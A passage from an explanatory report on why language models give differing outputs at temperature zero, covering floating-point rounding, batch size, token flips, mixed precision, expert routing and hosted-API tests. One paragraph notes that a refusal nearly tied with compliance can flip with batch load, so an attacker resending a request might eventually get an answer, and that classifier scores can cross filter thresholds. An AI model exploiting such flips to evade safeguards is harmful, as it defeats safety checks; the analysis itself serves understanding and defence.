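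1. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total.
2. The number of requests that a server processes together affects that order.
3. The different totals shift the logits slightly.
4. If two tokens have nearly the same logit, the shift can swap them, which is a token flip.
5. The new token joins the context, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

### Rounding and the order of addition

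Computers store a language model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a scale, as in 1.23 × 10³. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company published in September 2025, explains the consequences with numbers of three digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but three digits can hold only 1,250. Suppose that a program has to add 23.4 twice:

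- From left to right, 1,230 + 23.4 becomes 1,250, and 1,250 + 23.4 = 1,273.4 becomes 1,270.
- With the small numbers first, 23.4 + 23.4 = 46.8, and 1,230 + 46.8 = 1,276.8 becomes 1,280.

The same three numbers give two different totals because floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). The article also includes a script that adds eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their exact sum is zero, but the script produces 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

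Three digits is close to the precision many models use. They run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 bits for the fractional part of each number, or between two and three decimal digits. FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps 10 bits, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. Each logit depends on a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms, so the order of addition can affect the result at many points.

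### Parallel threads or batch size

A common explanation for why the order of summation changes is that a graphics processor runs many threads at once, which finish in an unpredictable order, and adds up their results as they arrive. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the order to thread scheduling.

Thinking Machines Lab quotes that passage and disagrees with it. Some programs for graphics processors add results in the order they arrive, but the forward pass of a language model (the computation of the logits from the text so far) normally contains no such step. In one test, a script multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and every result was identical to the last bit.

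The batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together, does change. In a large batch, each processor core has enough work to compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts at the end, which changes the order of addition. A second script multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The other rows are mathematically irrelevant, yet the results differed by as much as 1,669. The difference is this large because the script adds thousands of products of up to a million each. Running the script again gives the same difference, so the computation repeats exactly but lacks batch invariance.

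A server can be deterministic while its users see varying answers. Given the same requests, processed in the same way, it would return the same answers. But each user controls only one request, and the size of the batch, which can change the order of addition, depends on how busy the server is. The order can also depend on how the software divides up a long prompt, or on whether it reuses stored results from an earlier one. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted models vary at temperature zero. For commercial services, this is an inference from how such software works, since outsiders can't see the batches.

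Two other groups ran the control needed to test this account, which is to repeat a computation under identical conditions. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, studied text classifiers and got bitwise identical scores on every configuration they tested. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text through a language model by itself twice and saw no flips between the two passes in any valid run. Thread order could still matter in other software, but it doesn't explain the variation in these experiments.

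### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". From the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

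A repeat of the test used somewhat slower software that fixes the order of addition whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is stronger evidence than the scripts because changing the suspected cause removed all the variation, but it covers only one prompt and one model.

Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the birthplace are true. The difference at the 103rd token is a failure of reproducibility, but it leaves the answer just as acceptable. That token produced only two branches, so most of the 80 texts must have separated at later near-ties, which may not have been equally harmless.

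### How often tokens flip

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the most probable token changed between two runs of the same prompt. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, a logit gap of about 0.125. In the other, under a different configuration, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second.

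Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, counted token flips in five open models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming tasks. They compared each text generated in a batch with a reference text from batch-invariant software, and stopped counting once the two diverged, because later differences would mostly reflect the changed context. Between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent of tokens flipped, depending on the model and the task.

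That sounds rare, but a text has many tokens. If each token flips with probability 0.003, independently of the others, a text of 500 tokens contains at least one flip with probability

1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

So about 78 per cent of such texts would diverge, and at 1.3 per cent per token, nearly all would. A ten-token answer at the lower rate would diverge only 3 per cent of the time, which is one reason short labels look so much more stable than essays.

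Treating flips as independent is a reasonable approximation across many prompts, but not across repeated runs of a single prompt. A flip occurs only where the top tokens are nearly tied, and those places are fixed for a given text. At a rate of 0.3 per cent per token, 1,000 independent runs would have produced hundreds of flips within the first 102 tokens of the Feynman completions, but there were none. Some prompts may never produce a flip, while others may produce one whenever the server load changes.

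Yuan and colleagues write that small errors accumulate as a model generates text. Chu and colleagues looked for this build-up in the intermediate values that a model stores for each earlier token, and found no measurable drift before the text first differed from the reference. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in these values then jumped to more than 40 times its earlier level in a single step.

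In four of the five models, the reference token was among the batched run's top two candidates in at least 94 per cent of flips and always among its top three. In the fifth, a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, about 10 per cent of flips involved a token from outside the top 50. Slight rounding differences can't easily explain a jump that large, and the paper gives no other explanation. If flips occur only between near-tied tokens, a deterministic guarantee could in principle allow for them by requiring every text they might produce to be acceptable.

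### Beam search

Beam search depends on the same logits. As *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) describes, it ranks partial texts by log-probability, the sum of the logarithms of their token probabilities. Suppose it keeps k = 2 partial texts at each step and three candidates have log-probabilities of −4.100, −5.302 and −5.305. The search keeps the first two. If rounding lowers the second by 0.002 and raises the third by 0.002, the search keeps the third instead of the second and can no longer produce any text that begins with the second.

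A swap can also affect when the search ends. According to *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022), widely used software stops as soon as it has found k finished texts, returns the best of them and discards the unfinished ones. If a swap keeps a different partial text in the search and that text finishes early, the search can end before a better one is complete.

On the other hand, beam search can give the same text despite some flips that would change a greedy text. A search of width two could keep both "Queens" and "New York City", and their order wouldn't matter as long as both stayed in the beam. It is therefore unclear whether beam search is more or less repeatable than greedy decoding in practice. The groups that measured rounding in language models tested greedy decoding and sampling, but not beam search.

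### Precision, hardware and accuracy

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these effects change test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran each configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table shows how much accuracy varied on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest (AIME), and how many of 500 other mathematics problems (MATH500) did not produce the same text in all 12 configurations. Each cell lists the results for BF16, FP16 and FP32 in that order.

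| Model | AIME: standard deviation of accuracy, in points | MATH500: problems with differing texts, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 99.6 / 86.0 / 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 100 / 87.8 / 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 90.2 / 37.6 / 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 77.6 / 36.0 / 9.2 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write much longer answers. The paper's abstract understates the 9.15 by describing it as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". It is a standard deviation, and twelve values with a standard deviation that large must span at least 17 points. On a test of 30 problems, the best and worst results therefore differ by at least six problems, solely because of changes in hardware and batch size.

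The small test exaggerates the effect, though. On MATH500, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, while almost every text differed somewhere. Evidently, either most of the differences did not change the final answer, or new mistakes on some problems were offset by correct answers on others.

Length varied more than accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, the number of tokens written for the same problem had an average standard deviation of 9,190 in BF16, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Loops may partly explain this. Pipis and colleagues found that reasoning models often loop under greedy decoding, and a single changed token could start or end a loop.

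FP32 removed nearly all the variation, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. It also postponed what was left. On MATH500, the texts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B first diverged after an average of 65 tokens in BF16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in FP32. Higher precision makes flips rarer without ruling them out, as the 5.8 per cent of problems that still diverged show. (The paper's main text gives this figure as 2.2 per cent.)

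Rounding affects sampling too. Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem in each of six configurations. In FP32, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the same average accuracy in all six, which is very unlikely unless the random draws repeated. In BF16, its average accuracy varied across the configurations with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. These results fit the condition in Hydari and Iqbal's proof that a fixed seed reproduces a text only if the arithmetic also repeats.

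Changing the inference engine, the software that runs the model, can move scores even more. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines with the same weights, decoding settings and hardware, and found differences of up to 16.6 points on a benchmark. Some of this comes from the engines' different default rules for processing logits rather than from rounding. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) used one engine and changed only the component that computes attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens. This changed the text for 39 to 55 per cent of prompts.

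### Which probabilities move

A token's probability can shift while it remains the most likely choice, and comparisons of finished texts miss this. Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured the probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026). They ran each of ten questions from a general-knowledge test 50 times alongside other questions, in batches of 2 to 16. They used four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four kinds of processor, including Huawei's Ascend 910, and compared runs only up to the point where the texts first diverged.

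About 90 per cent of the probabilities they recorded hardly changed over the 50 runs. For roughly 1 per cent, the highest and lowest values were as much as five percentage points apart. The variation was largest for tokens with intermediate probabilities, roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and tiny for those with probabilities close to zero or one. It was similar across all four models and all four processors, and across versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

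The softmax function explains this pattern. Logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the same shift changes a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 1. With two tokens, increasing the logit gap by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.525, but raises a probability of 0.99 only to 0.991. Models therefore seem to differ more in how often their top tokens are nearly tied and how long their answers are than in how much their arithmetic varies between runs.

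Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding probably has a noticeable effect on sampled text as well. Rounding can certainly change which text a given seed produces, but it should usually have little effect on how often answers are good or bad. The bound from Zhao and colleagues limits the change in any token's probability to a factor of e^(2δ) at temperature one, and the difference between probabilities of 0.525 and 0.5 is small compared with the randomness that sampling adds deliberately.

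Classifiers show similar variation and are simpler to study because they don't generate text. Kasa and colleagues trained 180 of them and varied the conditions under which they ran. Changing the shape of the batch never changed a label in FP32, but in BF16 it changed a few, mostly where the two leading labels were close. It also moved up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between labels in BF16. A safety filter that blocks any message above a fixed score could therefore block a message in one batch and let it through in another.

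They also found a batch effect unrelated to rounding. Software often pads shorter texts with blanks so that all texts in a batch have the same length. In classifiers built on GPT-2, the padding came before the text and changed the position number of every real token, so the model received a different input. The label changed in about one in five of these comparisons. The problem disappeared when the software numbered only the real tokens.

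### Flips and the logit gap

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty examined near-ties most closely, in a November 2026 study. They ran fixed texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, first individually and then in a batch of 32, and recorded the logit gap at each of 32,640 positions. In FP16, 62 tokens (0.19 per cent) flipped.

All 62 flips happened at the 1,405 positions, 4.3 per cent of the total, where the gap was below 0.05. Of those positions, 4.4 per cent flipped. The largest change in any gap was 0.086, so no position with a gap wider than that could have flipped in this run. On another type of processor the typical change was almost the same, but the largest was 0.133.

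The limit of 0.05 applies only to FP16. The table shows the results of running the model in all three formats on one type of processor.

| Format | Bits for the fraction | Smallest non-zero change in the gap | Change exceeded at 1 position in 1,000 | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 45 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 |

The smallest change is exactly 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These ratios, 2³ and 2¹³, follow from the numbers of bits, because the smallest possible change is one step of the number format. The fourth column is more informative, as it also differs by a factor of exactly 8 between the two 16-bit formats but by only about 850 between FP16 and FP32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty explain that the coarse steps of the 16-bit formats hide most of the underlying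 error, while FP32 is fine enough to show it. A margin measured in one 16-bit format can therefore be converted to the other, but the same conversion would fail for FP32.

The gap of 1.15 in the earlier support agent example is about three times the size that BF16 changes exceeded at one position in a thousand. In the refusal example, where the model refused with probability 0.51, the gap was 0.04, which is less than one BF16 step in this model. A different batch alone could therefore switch the model between refusing and complying. An attacker who sent the same request at different times might eventually get an answer, even from a service that never samples.

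Apart from precision, the eight possible influences tested, including batch size and position in the text, had little effect on the size of the changes. Between batches of 2 and 64, the typical change varied by only 3 per cent, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics. This suggests that the software switches between a few fixed orders of addition. If so, the frequency of each result depends on how often each order is used, and the remaining variation is not random in the way that sampling is.

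Fu and colleagues repeated runs at each batch size with different questions alongside, and saw more variation in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues compared different processors at each batch size, and saw slightly less variation in larger ones. The studies measured different things, and neither trend looks like a general rule.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the effect disappears at some combinations of text length and batch size. In BF16, with texts of 256 tokens, batching changed the gap at about 54 per cent of positions. With texts of 512 tokens, it changed none at any batch size they tried. At 320 and 384 tokens, the gaps were unaffected in batches of 32 but not in batches of 8 or 16. Someone who tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the system was perfectly reproducible. The same operations gave bit-identical results on Apple's processors at every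 size checked, so the variation comes from how particular software arranges the sums and isn't an unavoidable result of rounding.

### Training a model to avoid near-ties

If flips need small gaps, training might be able to widen the gaps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = λ × max(0, m − gap)

Here m is the desired margin and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A position whose gap already exceeds m adds nothing to the penalty. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the change that rounding causes in the gap between the two tokens. Doubling is cautious because the percentile already measures the change in the gap, but training was most efficient at that value of m in four of the six models they compared.

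They then fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics problems, with and without the penalty, and compared its answers when it processed problems one at a time and in a batch of 32.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that diverged | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Token flips | 197 | 128 |
| Correct answers | 35.94% | 33.06% |

Answers averaged about 120 tokens in both cases, so shorter answers don't explain the improvement. The figures can also be used to check the independence assumption. The 197 flips across 256 questions amount to about 0.65 per cent of tokens. At that rate, the formula predicts that 54 per cent of 119-token answers would diverge, which is almost exactly the measured share. With the penalty, it predicts 39 per cent.

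The loss of 2.9 points in accuracy is considerable for a model that gets only about a third of the answers right. Larger margins do more harm. In a separate test on general text, the chosen margin raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.2 per cent, and a margin four times as large raised it by 39.5 per cent.

Training also did not improve the worst case. The remaining flips happened at the same typical gap as before, 0.125, because the penalty makes near-ties less common but does not eliminate them, and it does not affect the hardware's rounding. The benefit of training on mathematics did not carry over to programming tasks, where the model's answers diverged slightly more often than before. Two of the six models, GPT-2-medium and Pythia-410M, did not benefit at the chosen margin, and a rule that seemed to predict which models would benefit failed on further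 tests. All the trained models had fewer than half a billion parameters, so results could differ for larger ones.

The penalty also doesn't depend on whether the leading token is a good one. It trains the model to widen the lead of whichever token is already most likely, so if a harmful reply is slightly more likely than a refusal, this kind of training could make the harmful reply more reproducible.

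### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models also have near-ties inside the network. In each layer that has experts (specialised sub-networks), a router scores them and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If the lowest-scoring selected expert is nearly tied with the next one, a rounding difference can swap them. The token then passes through a different sub-network, so a tiny change in a score becomes a much larger change in the layer's output. Dense models use the whole network for every token, so rounding cannot change which sub-networks a token passes through.

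Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often two engines running Qwen3-30B-A3B routed the same token to different experts. They had the model answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one engine, then ran the same texts through a second engine designed for training. About 10 per cent of the routers' choices differed, and 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which only 8.0 per cent of tokens went to the same experts at all 24 layers in both engines.

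To test whether the routers caused the differences in output, Ma and colleagues recorded the first engine's routing choices and made the second engine use them. The divergence between the two engines' next-token distributions fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a comparable dense model. Routing therefore accounts for most of the extra divergence in this model. But two engines differ in more ways than one engine does at two batch sizes, so the 10 per cent probably overstates the effect of changing only the batch size.

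The model that described Feynman in 80 ways is also a mixture of experts, and routing may have increased the variation in its answers. It can only have done so by amplifying rounding differences, since fixing the order of addition made all the answers identical. In some designs, requests in a shared batch can also affect each other more directly. For example, each expert in the image models in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) accepts a limited number of tokens from the whole batch, so tokens from one input can take places that another input's tokens would have used.

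## Observations of hosted models given identical requests

Someone using a model through a company's programming interface (API) cannot control the batch, the processor or the software, and can only repeat the same request and compare the answers. Such comparisons measure what users get, but they cannot separate the effects of rounding from those of anything else that may have changed on the company's side. They also depend on the settings a company offers, and in 2026 several leading models stopped accepting temperature zero.

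### Ten runs of eight tests

*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's programs differed between runs even at temperature zero, and called the reason controversial. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025) measured this variation more broadly in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*. In February 2025 they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, and three open models through the hosting company Together. They set the temperature to zero and top-p to one, and fixed the seed.

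The multiple-choice questions came from eight tasks chosen at random from two standard benchmarks. Each task had 100 to 282 questions. Atil and colleagues ran each model on every task ten times with a few worked examples in the prompt and ten times without. The table shows the results with worked examples. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of questions on which all ten runs chose the same answer, and the second is the percentage on which all ten texts were identical.

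| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 99.6 / 46.0 | 96.4 / 46.0 | 98.4 / 64.0 | 96.0 / 86.0 | 84.8 / 50.0 |
| Naming shapes from code | 63.2 / 0 | 62.8 / 25.2 | 66.4 / 18.0 | 58.8 / 27.6 | 12.0 / 2.4 |
| Ordering three objects | 99.6 / 36.8 | 84.4 / 34.8 | 97.2 / 49.6 | 85.2 / 50.0 | 74.8 / 16.4 |
| Spotting a joke title | 95.2 / 0 | 66.0 / 5.6 | 94.4 / 10.8 | 88.4 / 47.6 | 70.4 / 24.8 |
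| Public relations | 92.7 / 37.3 | 87.3 / 82.7 | 81.8 / 17.3 | 96.4 / 73.6 | 62.7 / 10.9 |
| European history | 81.2 / 9.1 | 94.5 / 70.9 | 73.3 / 22.4 | 82.4 / 7.3 | 55.2 / 23.6 |
| Accounting | 66.7 / 4.6 | 91.1 / 76.6 | 69.5 / 0 | 89.0 / 52.1 | 23.4 / 0.7 |
| College mathematics | 50.0 / 0 | 89.0 / 76.0 | 25.0 / 0 | 22.0 / 0 | 7.0 / 0 |

GPT-4o answered each question ten times. When the task was to spot a joke title, the ten responses to a question were never all worded identically, but GPT-4o chose the same answer every time on 95.2 per cent of the questions. The variation in wording would hardly affect a program that reads only the chosen letter. In college mathematics, however, GPT-4o's choice changed between runs on half the questions.

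Atil and colleagues also counted how many questions each model got right in all ten runs, and how many in at least one. On the 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o got 69 right in a typical run, 44 in every run and 88 in at least one. Since it gave ten matching answers on 50 questions, it must have repeated the same wrong answer on six of them. For someone who needs the right answer every time, the relevant figure is the 44, which can only be found through repeated runs.

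Mixtral had the widest gap, also in this subject. It answered 3 questions correctly in every run and 75 correctly in at least one. No run scored 3 or 75 per cent, although the paper at one point treats the 72-point gap as a difference between runs. The largest difference in accuracy between two runs was about 15 points, roughly what chance alone would produce in a small test. If a model had an independent 30 per cent chance of getting each of 100 questions right, the best and worst of ten runs would typically differ by about 14 points.

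Longer answers matched each other less often, both in wording and in the choice itself. This fits the laboratory finding that each extra token is another chance for a flip, though models may also be least certain on the tasks that need long answers.

Atil and colleagues could not establish why the answers varied. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own processors without speed optimisations, its answers were identical every time, so the weights alone don't explain the variation. But their system differed from Together's in hardware, software and load, so they could not tell which of these mattered. They speculate that the variation comes from batching, splitting long prompts and reusing stored results. They also found that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 varied less, perhaps because no other customers shared it. Fine-tuning may equally have reduced the variation by widening the gaps between the model's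 logits.

### Repeating one request many times

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, put 200 questions to GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, through Microsoft's Azure service, asking each one 100 times at temperature zero. Their figures imply that only 26 of the questions got the same text every time, even though the answers were cut off at 32 tokens.

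To express the variation as one number, they sampled from two small open models at many temperatures and looked for the temperature at which each model's outputs repeated about as often as the hosted model's. For GPT-4.1 nano, the matching temperatures were 0.05 and 0.10, which average to a "background temperature" of 0.075. On 30 questions, the averages were 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.015 for Grok 3 mini. Claude Sonnet 4, accessed through Amazon, always returned identical text, so its background temperature was zero.

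Low-temperature sampling is a reasonable comparison for rounding because both mostly affect near-ties. At a temperature of 0.05, a second-ranked token is chosen about 12 per cent of the time if its logit is 0.1 below the top token's, but only about once in 22,000 draws if it is 0.5 below. However, estimates of the background temperature differ by a factor of two depending on the reference model, and the real frequencies may change with server load, so an estimate from one week does not support a probabilistic guarantee for the next.

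Not every Claude model matches Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports exact-match rates of 98.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 58.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 over ten repeats at temperature zero.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (November 2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues sent one prompt to GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed, then merged the responses into a tree to see where they diverged. Each node is an opening stretch of text that one or more responses share. About 95 per cent of nodes had only one continuation, 5 per cent had two, and 0.2 per cent had more. The model's output was therefore nearly deterministic at most points and variable at a few, much like the 80 answers about Richard Feynman.

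However, the 95 per cent figure makes the service look more repeatable than it was. If 1,000 responses of 100 tokens split into two groups after the tenth token and never split again, the tree would have 190 nodes and one fork. More than 99 per cent of its nodes would have a single continuation, but there would be two different texts. The figure also includes nodes that only one response reaches, which can't fork.

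Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on their own machine with Llama-3.1-8B, and 99.8 per cent of nodes had only one continuation. They attribute much of the difference to the hosted environment. That is plausible, but the two tests used different models, and one model may have more near-ties on that prompt.

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) tested small models with sampling on, which makes their results useful for comparison. They asked each multiple-choice question ten times at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. On a general-knowledge test, the instruction-following version of Llama-3-8B was consistent on 79 per cent of questions at the lowest temperature and 50 per cent at the highest, but its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of less than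 half a point across the ten runs at each temperature. Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 98 per cent of questions at the lowest temperature and 94 per cent at the highest.

In most of these trials, a model could write only three tokens, enough to give a letter. Llama-3-70B, an earlier model of the same size, gave ten matching answers to only a quarter of the college mathematics questions at temperature zero. The questions and thresholds differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that answer length and question difficulty can matter more than whether sampling is on.

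Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial services because these may contain undisclosed caches. A cache that returns a stored answer to a repeated request would make a service look perfectly repeatable even if the model's own output varied. An outside test that finds no variation, such as the one on Claude Sonnet 4, can't rule out caching.

### The settings that users can still choose

Users of many reasoning models can no longer follow the advice to use greedy decoding, because they cannot select it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature and top-p settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. Some GPT-6 models can run with reasoning switched off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot. LiteLLM, which makes software for managing requests to models, confirms that OpenAI rejects GPT-6 Astra requests that set a temperature.

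Anthropic made a similar change with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) explains that setting temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but its default causes an error. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists these parameters as removed for Claude Sonnet 5 too.

| Models | Can the user choose temperature zero? |
|---|---|
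| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 | No |
| Gemini 3 | Yes, but Google strongly recommends 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No, the service ignores the setting |

Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and its *Migration guides* cover each one separately, so developers need to check the settings for each model. Beam search is even harder to get. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, lists no setting that turns it on.

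OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* states that the service, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7. An error would tell the user that greedy decoding is unavailable. Without one, a researcher who asked for temperature zero would get ordinary sampled answers and could easily mistake the differences between them for the variation that remains under greedy decoding.

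A fixed seed would be the next best option, since it makes sampling repeatable when the arithmetic repeats. OpenAI still lists a seed setting as a beta feature on its reference page, where it promises a "best effort" to return the same result and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". But according to *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, the company has marked the setting as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface, Responses. GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through Responses, so if the post is right, a developer who builds an agent on that model can't fix the temperature or the seed.

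The companies that host these models have never promised exact repetition. When OpenAI introduced the seed parameter, it warned in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) that outputs would be only mostly consistent. It has since archived the page. A May 2024 version of Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* describes some variation as "not uncommon" even when the seed and the reported system configuration both match. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that Google called its outputs at temperature zero "mostly" deterministic. The post on Claude Opus 4.7 reports Anthropic's statement that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs. None of these statements gives a failure rate, so they don't guarantee even a probability of repetition.

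OpenAI makes a firmer promise about format. Its Structured Outputs feature, which GPT-6 Astra supports, ensures that an answer matches a JSON layout supplied by the developer. Users of that model have no way to request the same answer twice, but they can keep the syntax consistent between runs even if the content varies.

People can still use greedy decoding by turning reasoning off in some GPT-6 models or by running an open model themselves. Those who need OpenAI's strongest reasoning models generally have to accept sampling, so the reply to the sceptics describes an option they don't have.

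### Telling residual variation from other changes

Two identical requests may not give the model identical inputs. A service may insert the current date into its instructions, and a web search can return different pages an hour later. GPT-6 can keep reasoning while a tool runs, so the same result may arrive earlier in one run than in another. In a conversation, a different first reply also changes the input for the second. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* found high unreliability at temperature zero and attributed it to small differences that compound over tokens and turns.

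Changed inputs are the easiest cause for an outside developer to check if they control the tools. They can save every tool result and replay the run with the saved results at the same points. If the answers now match, changed inputs probably caused the earlier difference. Hidden text added by the provider can still differ between runs.

Updates to the model are harder to detect. Some names always point to the latest version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on August 6, 2026, and again on October 7. A developer who keeps using that name gets a different model without changing any code. Dated names avoid this because each refers to a fixed version. GPT-4o, for instance, has separate versions from August and November 2024. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, OpenAI recommends fixed versions for consistent behaviour but lists only the undated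 "gpt-6-astra".

The servers, software and batch can change even when the model version is fixed. OpenAI therefore returns a code called the system fingerprint with some answers, and OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says answers may differ when this code changes. If two answers differ but the fingerprint is the same, residual variation is a likelier explanation than a change in the system. The fingerprint is a weak signal, however, because users in the forum thread *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed* complain that most models they checked returned no working fingerprint.

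Without a fingerprint, the timing of changes gives some indication of whether the model was updated. A tester can send the same set of prompts every hour for several weeks. If a prompt alternates between two texts within minutes, an update is unlikely to be the cause, whereas a text that disappears on a particular day and never returns suggests one. A change in how often each text appears is less reliable evidence. If a prompt gives text A on 90 of 100 runs one week and on 50 of 100 the next, chance alone would almost never produce a change that large, but a busier server might. An update can also make the two texts alternate for a while if the company moves its traffic to the new version gradually.

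Token probabilities would give stronger evidence. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a logit at least 4.6 higher than that of any other token, and in the laboratory tests rounding rarely changed the gap between two logits by even a tenth of that. If such a token is no longer the most likely, the weights, the software or the input has probably changed, although Chu and colleagues found some large, unexplained jumps in one model. But OpenAI withholds token probabilities whenever a GPT-6 model reasons, so users cannot make this check on the same requests for which they cannot set the temperature.

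Companies that serve the same open weights can also give different results. Rinberg and colleagues list possible reasons, such as different prompt templates and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. The laboratory comparison of inference engines shows how large such effects can be. A tester can detect a difference between two hosts by alternating requests between them and comparing the variation between hosts with the variation within each one.

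Rinberg and colleagues describe two statistical tests that compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Both need only outside access to the service, but they compare distributions of many answers and cannot verify any single one. A stricter method compares each token with what the trusted copy would produce from the same seed. Within 300 tokens, it can detect with almost no errors that a model's weights have been compressed to 4 bits, but the provider has to use a known seed and sampling procedure.

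Customers can't identify the cause of even a clear difference between hosts, because a new template and compressed weights can both lower the same score. They have the same problem with variation within one service. A customer who sees "Queens" on one request and "New York City" on the next can't tell whether the cause was a larger batch, a different processor or a reused piece of an earlier prompt. Only someone who controls the software, as Thinking Machines Lab did, can change one thing at a time to find out.

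## Inference systems built to return identical outputs

Operators of a model's software can remove the variation that customers can only observe. Thinking Machines Lab did this by changing the software. Its 1,000 answers to the question about Richard Feynman had included 80 distinct texts, and after the change all 1,000 were identical. Other groups have since built systems that aim for the same result with less loss of speed. Operators therefore accept the remaining variation for the sake of speed, and it isn't inherent in language models.

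### Fixing the order of addition

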